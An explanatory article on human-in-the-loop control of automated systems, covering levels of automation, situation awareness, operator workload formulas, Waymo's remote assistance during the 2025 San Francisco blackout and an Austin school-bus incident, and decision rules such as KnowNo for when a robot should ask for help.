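# Human-in-the-loop control of AI systems under ambiguity and time pressure

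## What a person in the loop is there to do

In human-in-the-loop control, an automated system needs a person's input before it takes certain actions. People also use the phrase loosely for any arrangement in which a person can affect a system's actions as they happen. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that control engineers study, and the phrase now appears in writing on robots, self-driving cars, software agents and weapons. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system while it acts. The operator's job is hardest when the situation is unclear and changing quickly, because that is when a correction is most likely to matter and there is the least time to work out what it should be.

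In an invented case, a river has flooded a town and the water is still rising. One operator, in a school on high ground, directs six search drones, which fly their own search patterns, avoid obstacles and mark warm shapes that may be people. The operator receives conflicting reports. A caller says a family is on a roof in Mill Street, a neighbour says a boat picked them up an hour ago, and a thermal camera shows something warm on the roof that could be a child or a dog. Real disaster work also combines people and machines. The response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, used soldiers, police, search dogs and drones, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that people had to process the drones' output by hand after the flights.

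### In, on and out of the loop

An operator is in the loop if a drone must wait for her approval before descending below the rooftops. She is on the loop if the drone descends by itself while she watches and can call it back. People are out of the loop if it descends and nobody can intervene. Writers on autonomous weapons use the same three labels.

Others define these terms differently. Barshi (2024), writing about pilots and dispatchers, uses "in the loop" for direct control of the machine, which would exclude an operator who only approves. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes a scheme for drivers that Merat and colleagues proposed in 2019. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the road is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop. Merat's scheme depends on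 where the driver's attention is, while the drone example depends on what the design permits. An operator who has an override button but has turned away to answer the phone is therefore on the loop in the drone example's sense but out of the loop in Merat's.

On either test, the labels describe when a person has a say, but not what that person can change. Suppose each drone needs the operator's approval before it descends, and her screen offers only a yes and a no. She has decided that the neighbour is right and the family has gone, but she has no way to enter that. If she refuses the descent, the drone flies on, and four minutes later another drone working from the same list requests approval to descend over the same roof. A colleague who is only on the loop, but who can remove Mill Street from the list for all six drones, has more control over the search than she does.

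There are four things an operator might be able to change:

- The goal, meaning what counts as success. The drones stop looking for anyone at all and look first for people who cannot swim or walk.
- The system's picture of the situation, meaning the facts and estimates it works from. The footbridge has gone, and the Mill Street roof is empty.
- The plan, meaning the order and method of the work. The north bank comes before the south bank.
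- The next action. This drone climbs, now.

An input that changes the goal, the picture or the plan is a correction. Steering is the wider term, and covers any input that changes what the system does next, even if the goal, picture and plan stay the same. If the operator turns one drone away from Mill Street without correcting the picture, the drones will keep going back and she will have to keep turning them away, whereas she would only have to correct the picture once. But a drone ten metres from a power line needs a command to climb before she corrects the picture.

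Human input varies in timing as well as content. With continuous input, the operator can make adjustments at any moment, such as by moving a control stick or redrawing a search area mid-flight. With approval at a checkpoint, she can intervene only at moments the designer chose, and can usually decide only on the proposal in front of her. Reviewing afterwards, such as going through the day's footage in the evening, can improve tomorrow's search but comes too late to help someone who was on a roof today.

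### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Nobody can fly six drones by hand, so the operator uses supervisory control, which means she sets goals for the automated system, monitors it and intervenes at intervals. In the standard account, by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, the computer runs its own control loop through its own sensors and motors, while the person programs it from time to time and continually receives information from it. Sheridan gave the supervisor five jobs: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the result.

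Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish the supervisor from two other roles. A monitor scans displays and waits for a critical event. A passive information processor follows another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. A supervisor can also choose a plan for dealing with a fault, redirect the system to a new goal, or shift manual control back and forth. By this description, an operator who can only approve or reject the system's actions is a passive information processor. She is usually said to be in the loop, but Kaber and Endsley count the work in all three roles as out-of-the-loop performance because none of them involves direct control in real time.

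In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much the machine does. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level higher, it carries the action out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the highest level, it acts without any reference to the person. The change from approval to veto roughly corresponds to the difference between having a person in the loop and having one on the loop.

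A single scale of automation combines kinds of work that a designer can automate separately. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have a low or high level of automation independently of the others.

| Stage | Low automation, in the drone case | High automation, in the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator points each camera | Each drone aims its camera at anything warm |
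| Analysing information | The operator compares images with phone calls | Software estimates the chance that each roof holds people |
| Deciding | The operator picks the next roof | Software picks the next roof |
| Acting | The operator flies the descent | The drone flies the descent |

A design might almost completely automate the first two stages and the last, and leave the decision to a person. This may give the person less control than it seems to. If the software's estimate for the Mill Street roof is wrong and the operator sees only that estimate, she will base her decision on wrong information.

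Endsley and Kaber built a similar ten-level taxonomy around monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and tested it on thirty university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they got there, though there were always too many to catch. The students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped with implementation and left the strategy to them, and fewer when it helped generate strategies. They missed the most boxes under fully manual control. Each trial was a ten-minute game, so the result is weak evidence about a rescue, but it shows that the kind of help matters as well as the amount.

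Critics have objected that such taxonomies fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. According to the National Academies committee, Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change during a task and that the taxonomies give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. This answers the first objection, but the second is harder to answer because taking away part of a person's job may change how well they can do the rest.

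### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had made that case in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft.

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. In practice this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
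2. Taking over requires manual skill, and unused skill decays. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice. Takeovers also come when something has gone wrong, so they call for more skill than ordinary running does.
3. Taking over requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire and keep only by using it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.
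4. Taking over requires an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who must act at once acts on very little information.
5. Watching does not fill these gaps. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.
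6. The designers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can. The person therefore cannot check its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already in active control could do. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

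Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot stopped compensating, and the jet fell thousands of feet before it came back under control.

The sixth premise, which concerns a person checking a computer's working, applies least fully to the flood. Bainbridge is surely right that the operator cannot recompute six flight paths. But the computer never received the neighbour's phone call or the rescue commander's decision to put the care home first. The operator has this information and can supply it without being faster than the drones. This suggests that her most useful contributions will often be to the goal and the picture of the situation, and that an interface that only lets her approve the next action limits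 her to what she does worst.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on work in each shift, or simulator practice where that was not possible, and automatic shutdown wherever shutdown was simple and cheap. She did not recommend going back to manual control. She also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that human factors as a discipline tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of its remedies would work without that variation. Software practitioners have also taken up Bainbridge's paper. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies it to offices where a person monitors AI agents that do the work. The analogy is reasonable, but premises two and three depend on years of lost practice, and few offices have used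 agents for that long.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge's fourth premise later became known as situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator sees the warm shape, understands that it may be a child on a roof, and expects the water to reach the gutter in twenty minutes. To measure situation awareness, experimenters freeze a simulation at a random moment and ask the participant what is going on.

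The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor an automated system are slower to notice when it fails, and worse at taking over, than people who have been controlling it. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a car-navigation task that used an expert system, a program that reaches recommendations from stored rules. In the five conditions, participants chose routes without help, chose with the system's advice, let the system act only with their consent, let it act unless they vetoed, or left everything to it. Then the system failed and they had to choose alone.

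In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants took longer to make decisions after the automation failed when their situation awareness had been low, and full automation reduced awareness more than intermediate levels did. Participants understood the situation less well but could still report low-level information, which suggests that they had not simply stopped looking. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss to participants receiving conclusions instead of working them out themselves. If they are right, telling operators to pay closer attention will not help much.

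*The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilots, too, had better situation awareness when they resolved air traffic conflicts manually or interactively than when the automation resolved them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that, in a simulated targeting task, pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final targeting step than when the computer did all the targeting.

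*User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight-deck automation, cites a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues, in which more automation was associated with better performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and manual skill. The gains come in routine operation and the losses when something fails. Sources disagree about how much an intermediate level of automation helps. The Chinese review cites Endsley and Kiris as evidence that it can make up for the lost awareness. The National Academies committee considered a wider body of experiments and found that intermediate levels improve awareness, but generally not by enough to overcome the problem. The committee's conclusion is safer, because an intermediate level can preserve more awareness than full automation without making up for the whole loss.

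Drivers face the same problem under conditional automation, where the car drives itself until it asks the person to take over. They often turn to other things, which *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes as reducing their awareness and making their responses slower and less effective. Silent failures, in which the car gives no warning, are harder to handle. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested interfaces meant to help drivers catch such failures themselves. In its analysis, the interfaces improved takeovers largely through situation awareness, with no significant direct effect. This kind of analysis cannot prove the causal order, but the result fits the view that understanding the situation matters more than having the controls within reach in determining whether a person can use them.

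The National Academies committee points out that making a system more transparent helps only once the person is paying attention to it. The operator in the school above the flood can't use a clear explanation of why the fourth drone is leaving Mill Street while watching the second drone.

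## How much time a person has to correct a system

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that a system needs correcting and the last moment when a correction can still change the outcome. It may last two seconds or most of an afternoon. In that time, the operator has to notice the sign, understand what it means, decide what to do and enter a command. The command then has to travel to the machine, and the machine has to carry it out. If these six steps together take longer than the window, even a good correction fails.

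Two cases from the flood, with invented times, show how the sum works. In the first, the neighbour rings back to confirm that the Mill Street family is safe. A drone is ninety seconds from the empty roof, and the operator wants to take the roof off the list before the drone arrives and uses several minutes of battery on a descent. In the second, a power line comes into a drone's camera view 40 metres ahead. At 5 metres a second, the drone will reach it in 8 seconds.

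| Step | Empty roof | Power line | What could shorten the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15 s | 3 s | An alert, so that she need not be watching |
| Understanding | 20 s | 2.5 s | Showing the news or the hazard next to the drone it concerns |
| Deciding | 10 s | 1 s | Rules agreed in advance for common cases |
| Entering the command | 8 s | 2 s | One key for "stop", one tap to delete a roof |
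| Transmission | 1 s | 0.5 s | A better radio link, though there is little left to save |
| Effect | 6 s | 2 s | Flying slower, so that the drone stops sooner |
| Total | 60 s | 11 s | |
| Window | 90 s | 8 s | |

The first correction fits with half a minute to spare. The second comes three seconds too late, and the drone hits the line.

Better design could, in theory, make the response fast enough in the second case. If an alert cuts noticing to one second and a stop key cuts entry to half a second, the total falls to 7.5 seconds. That leaves a margin of only half a second, and people are sometimes much slower than these typical times. It is easier to give the operator more time. At half the speed she has 16 seconds, which is enough for her original 11-second response. The designer could also have the drone brake by itself whenever it detects a wire and let the operator decide where to send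 it next.

The three seconds for noticing also assume that she is already looking at the right drone. She has six of them.

### How many drones one person can direct

Fan-out is the number of systems one operator can direct at once without loss of performance. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who work on human-robot interaction, gave a simple estimate of it in 2003. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it going again:

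fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, an operator can serve six others before the first needs her again. She can therefore handle 120/20 + 1 = 7 drones.

With seven drones, however, the operator is busy for the full 140 seconds of each cycle. The formula gives the largest fleet she can handle if the timetable is perfectly regular, there are no phone calls, and no two drones need her at once. It also assumes she can switch from one drone to the next without having to work out what the new one has been doing.

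Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time to interaction time, in a 2008 study of operators who supervise several uncrewed aircraft:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding twenty seconds of waiting lowers the answer to 120/40 + 1 = 4, so the operator's six drones, which were within her capacity under the first formula, now exceed it. Cummings and Mitchell counted several kinds of waiting. An aircraft may wait behind others in a queue, while the operator works out what is happening, or because she has not realised that it needs attention. In their simulations, the last of these, a failure of situation awareness, caused most of the delay.

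The second formula treats all waiting time as reducing the operator's capacity. This is correct when she spends the wait working out what the drone is doing, since she can do nothing else meanwhile. But the formula underestimates her capacity when a drone is only waiting its turn, because she is doing useful work on another drone.

Under either formula, building drones that can work alone for longer would be an improvement. But fuller automation also reduces the operator's situation awareness, as in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, so some of the gain in neglect time may be lost to additional waiting.

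### Requests that arrive together

Many systems send the operator a request for input, called an escalation, rather than relying on the operator to notice trouble. Until the operator answers, the system takes a fallback action, such as slowing down or holding position. Escalation shortens the first step in the window, noticing the problem, but adds a queue where requests wait before the operator begins the remaining steps.

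The wait in a queue depends on utilisation, the share of the operators' time that requests take up. In the simplest standard model, with one operator and requests that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the average request length multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. If requests average 20 seconds, a drone waits an average of 20 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, and three minutes when the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time. Above 100 per cent, requests arrive faster than the operator can handle them, so the backlog grows for as long as that lasts and there is no stable average wait.

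When seventy people share one queue and each takes 30 seconds a request, the corresponding formula gives an average wait of only a second or two at 90 per cent utilisation, because somebody is nearly always about to become free. Large teams are therefore efficient, but their managers get very little warning from waiting times before the team is overwhelmed.

Both formulas treat requests as independent, but in an emergency they usually aren't. If a squall hits the town and all six drones request help at once, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each will reach the last one after 100 seconds. If that drone had a 90-second window, she will miss it, even though she has been idle for most of the morning. Average workload is a poor guide to this kind of failure because one event causes all of the requests.

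### Waymo's remote assistance

Robotaxis use this arrangement on public roads. When a driverless car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who may be a thousand miles away. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these agents: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the findings, states that all seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how busy the agents are.

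The companies were more willing to describe what agents may do. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares its agents to a dispatcher who advises a human driver. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's agents can approve or suggest a manoeuvre, and the onboard system can reject, adjust or delay it. Tesla gives its agents more control, letting them drive a car themselves as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

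Human agents at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, advise its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents answer specific requests from a car, which can use or reject their answers. According to Waymo's reply to a senator, their work ranges from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo has also built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

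Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they are not on the loop in the usual sense. Only the software can detect a problem during that time. If it misinterprets a street without flagging uncertainty, it sends no request and no agent looks.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars, far more than any operator could watch. By the fan-out formula, if a request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, each car has to run for about 21 minutes between requests for the agents to keep up. The 30 seconds is an invented figure, since Waymo gives only "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers, which reduces the load further.

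### How much the network delay matters

Senator Markey asked companies detailed questions about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote agent. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, Nuro reported 200, and Zoox gave a worst case of 333. Motional's signals take 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey interprets this variation as a sign that each company is setting its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a limit for remote assistance.

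A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds it takes to reach Waymo's overseas centres. That delay would matter to someone steering remotely, but it makes little difference to an agent answering a question about a stationary car, who spends seconds reading the scene. Most of the time in the exchange goes on understanding and deciding, or on waiting for an agent to become free.

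A delayed answer can do harm if the scene has changed by the time it arrives. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Zoox told the senator that its cars would not act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality. An expiry time is a sensible precaution because the command then includes the deadline for acting on it.

Markey's office also found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions, for staff in the United States. If using overseas agents carries a risk, it probably lies more in the understanding step, where an agent has to recognise an unfamiliar street sign or signal, than in the delay in sending data overseas.

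### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. It also said that 829 cars operated in the area affected by the blackout at some point between noon and 11 p.m. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also reports a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog that delayed the answers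 and added to the congestion.

Most crossings probably went well, but the failures came close together. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is presumably a count of stoppages, since it can't be a count of cars if only 829 were in the area. The agency also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

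People on the street could see which cars were in the way, but they had to reach Waymo by telephone, and this second queue added to the delay. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo has not published the request rate. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference in January, the company's representative largely repeated the earlier explanation and spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders. A rough calculation can still show how a team that copes easily on an ordinary day could fall behind. The 70 agents and 3,000 cars are the February figures. The request rates in the table are invented, as is the assumption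 that each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, which lets the team answer 140 a minute. The calculation also puts 800 cars in the dark area at once, which is a high estimate because the 829 cars came and went over eleven hours.

| Situation (invented request rates) | Requests per minute | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: every car sends one request an hour | 50 | 36% |
| Blackout: 800 cars send one every 4 minutes, the rest one an hour | 237 | 169% |
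| The same blackout with 140 agents | 237 | 85% |
| The same blackout with 70 agents, but the 800 cars send one every 12 minutes | 103 | 74% |

In the second row, the backlog grows at first by 97 requests a minute. Because a waiting car sends no further requests, the backlog levels off when about 500 cars are standing still. Each request then keeps a car waiting for a little over three and a half minutes. If the agents answer in order of arrival, about a quarter of the waiting cars are in places where the lights are working.

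The real queue may have been worse than this, because the calculation assumes that a car drives off as soon as it has its answer. On the day, some robotaxis were blocking others. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately. He also speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

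### Ways to shorten the queue

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment. It now gives the cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". In the table, this is the move from the second row to the fourth. It works at least as well there as doubling the staff, and costs much less.

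The drawback is that cars make more crossings on the software's judgement alone. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the agents' answers used to change what a car did, which Waymo also hasn't published. If the agents nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the checks added a lot of delay and very little safety. In a blackout, a system deciding whether to request a check at a dark junction also has to account for how many other cars are requesting one.

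Other remedies change the size of the fleet or the team. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors its agents' workload and, when it is too high, offers fewer robotaxis or brings in more agents. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who added waiting time to the fan-out formula, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo has since set up a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA, but declined to tell the city's supervisors when it would have more capacity.

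What a system does while it waits for a person matters as much as the length of the queue. A car can wait harmlessly at the kerb, but waiting in the middle of a junction can be dangerous. Smith argues that a car should not count as Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Level 4 is the engineering grade for vehicles that can reach a safe stop without a person's help. His argument is persuasive, because a stopped car can hold up an ambulance even when the delay does no harm to the car itself.

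Stoppages have continued since the blackout. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* describes a massive backup of stalled Waymos around the Fourth of July in 2026, after which the mayor asked the state for new standards. The same kind of queue may not have caused this backup, but the backup makes it harder to treat the blackout as a freak event.

### The Austin school bus

In Austin, Texas, a human agent answered an automated car's question while the car was still waiting, but the answer was wrong. The best source is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

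At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there were no crashes.

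The NTSB gives no times for the question or the answer, so people outside the investigation can't tell how long the agent took. But the car was stopped when it sent the question and didn't move until it received the answer, so the answer came in time. The failure was in understanding or deciding, or possibly in pressing the wrong button. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the senator's report criticises the lack of American licences among Waymo's overseas staff. The bus was already displaying its signals when the car stopped for it, so even with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, the agent would have seen a bus with its stop arms out. A frozen or badly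 framed picture remains possible.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and a "No" to either one releases the car. Time pressure is another possibility. Waymo told the senator that it measures agents on correctness and handling time, and an agent trying to keep handling time short might answer before looking properly. There is no evidence yet that this happened in Austin.

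Senator Markey's third question, why the car followed the advice, is his best. All seven companies had assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, and he thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The assurance is more plausible when the car can recognize the mistake itself. If an agent suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it, the car has its own grounds for refusing. In Austin, the car had sent the question because its software had not determined whether the signals were active, so it had much weaker grounds for rejecting the answer.

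This was one of many such incidents, and the agents may have had no part in most of them. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March 2026. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, so in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began examining whether it had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

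There was no need to hurry on 12 January. The car was empty and had already stopped where the law required, so it could have stayed there until the bus drove away.

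## Ambiguity, and when a system should ask

Waymo's remote agents can help only after a car sends a question, so the car's software has to detect when it needs help. The usual reason to ask is ambiguity, which means that two or more interpretations of an instruction or a scene are plausible and call for different actions. If every interpretation leads to the same action, the system doesn't need to ask. For example, a drone that marks people on roofs does not need to ask whether a warm shape is a man or a woman, because it would mark the person either way.

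The operator's drones can run into four kinds of trouble, and a question does not help equally with all of them.

- An unclear instruction. The operator types "search the houses by the bridge", and the town has a road bridge and a footbridge. She knows which one she meant, so a short question settles it.
- An unclear scene. The warm shape on the Mill Street roof could be a child or a dog. The operator sees the same blurred image as the software, so a lower pass over the roof may tell them more than a question would.
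- A goal that has changed since the instruction. At nine o'clock she sent the drones to the north bank. At half past nine the care home on the south bank lost its generator, and the rescue commander now wants the drones there. Their instruction is perfectly clear and out of date, and nothing in their data gives them a reason to ask.
- A situation nobody foresaw. A family in a rowing boat starts to follow a drone, thinking that it will lead them to safety. The drone can search, mark or return to base, and none of these fits. A question that offers the operator only those options will not help her much.

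Uncertainty about the facts is different from ambiguity in the instruction. If the operator names one roof and nobody knows how likely it is that anyone is on it, the instruction is still clear. The drone should go and look without asking her, because she doesn't know the odds either.

Two people's orders can also conflict. If the commander sends the drones north and the fire chief sends them south, both orders are clear, so asking what each person meant won't resolve the conflict. The system needs a rule about whose order counts. Averaging the two would send the drones somewhere neither person wanted. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) list conflicting feedback as an open problem in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, a research agenda from the US Army's research laboratory. They note that most methods for guiding a machine with human feedback either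 learn from one person or treat a group's feedback as if it came from one person.

### The rule for asking

Suppose the operator tells a drone to follow "the boat", and two boats are moving off in opposite directions. The software estimates a 70 per cent chance that she means the nearer one. Following the wrong boat would be a loss of 10, on whatever scale she uses. If the drone follows the nearer boat without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

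Asking has costs too. While the drone hovers, both boats get further away, which costs 0.5 a second. The question also interrupts the operator, who has to leave another drone and find her place again afterwards. Call that 0.5. The drone should ask when

p × L > c × t + k

where p is the chance that its preferred reading is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong reading, c is the cost of each second of delay, t is the wait in seconds and k is the cost of the interruption.

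| What the drone does | Expected loss from a wrong reading | Cost of delay | Cost of interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the nearer boat at once | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Hovers and asks, answer in 4 s | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hovers and asks, answer in 8 s | 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Climbs to keep both boats in view and asks, answer in 8 s | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Asking is worthwhile only if the wait, t, is less than five seconds. Since t includes any time the question spends in a queue, a drone might be right to ask a question on a quiet morning but wrong to ask it during a squall, when the queue is longer.

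The last row adds a fallback action, in which the drone climbs until its camera covers both boats. This reduces the loss from delay to 0.1 per second, so waiting up to 25 seconds for an answer is now worthwhile. The fallback lowers the total from 4.5 to 1.3, whereas getting the operator to answer twice as fast would have lowered it to 2.5. A poor fallback increases the loss from delay, as when a robotaxi waits in the middle of a junction.

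The example so far assumes that the operator always answers correctly. If she picks the wrong boat one time in ten, her errors add an expected loss of 1. The expected loss for the four-second hover is then 3.5, which is more than for following the nearer boat at once, but the climb is still worthwhile at 2.3. The remote agent's "No" in Austin shows that the calculation should include operator error. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when robots should carry out, question or refuse an instruction, proves the general rule that asking is best when the loss from the question itself, plus the expected loss from whatever the robot decides after the answer, is less than the expected loss from the best choice it could make without asking.

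A system should be more certain before it acts when the possible loss is larger. Derner's main table of losses assigns 1 to a needless question about a clear instruction, 5 to carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 20 to carrying out an unsafe one. If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should act when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If the instruction might instead be unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 95 per cent. At a probability of 90 per cent, the robot should therefore act in the first case and ask in the second.

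These losses express a preference, as Derner points out, and nobody has measured them. An operator would struggle to say whether following the wrong boat is a loss of 10 or 20, but she could probably say that it is much worse than a ten-second delay, which is often enough to apply the rule.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The rule also needs p, the chance of error, and a language model's own estimate of p may be far off. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) handles this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The paper's system, KnowNo, lets a robot that plans with a language model decide when to ask for help. The steps below show how it works, and the drone figures in steps 3 and 4 are invented.

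1. The designers collect a calibration set, which is a sample of situations in which a person has labelled the correct action. Ren and colleagues used 400, and labelling them took between one and a half and four hours.
2. For each situation, the language model writes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question.
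3. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and look at the probability the model gave to the correct action in each of the 400 situations. If ε is 15 per cent, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the threshold. (The position is 401 × 0.85, rounded up. KnowNo goes slightly lower still, in case the sample was a lucky one.) Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.08.
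4. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability at or above the threshold. For "search the houses by the bridge", the model gives 0.62 to the road bridge, 0.27 to the footbridge and less than 0.08 to each of the others. Two actions remain plausible.
5. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose between them, and the person can stop the robot if none is right.

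The method guarantees that the set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.15, the robot succeeds in at least 85 per cent of new situations if the person always chooses correctly from the set. For multi-step tasks, where each action affects what the robot sees next, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

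The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gets a lower threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 in planning tests for a kitchen robot, the robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time with either model, but the share of situations in which it needed help rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

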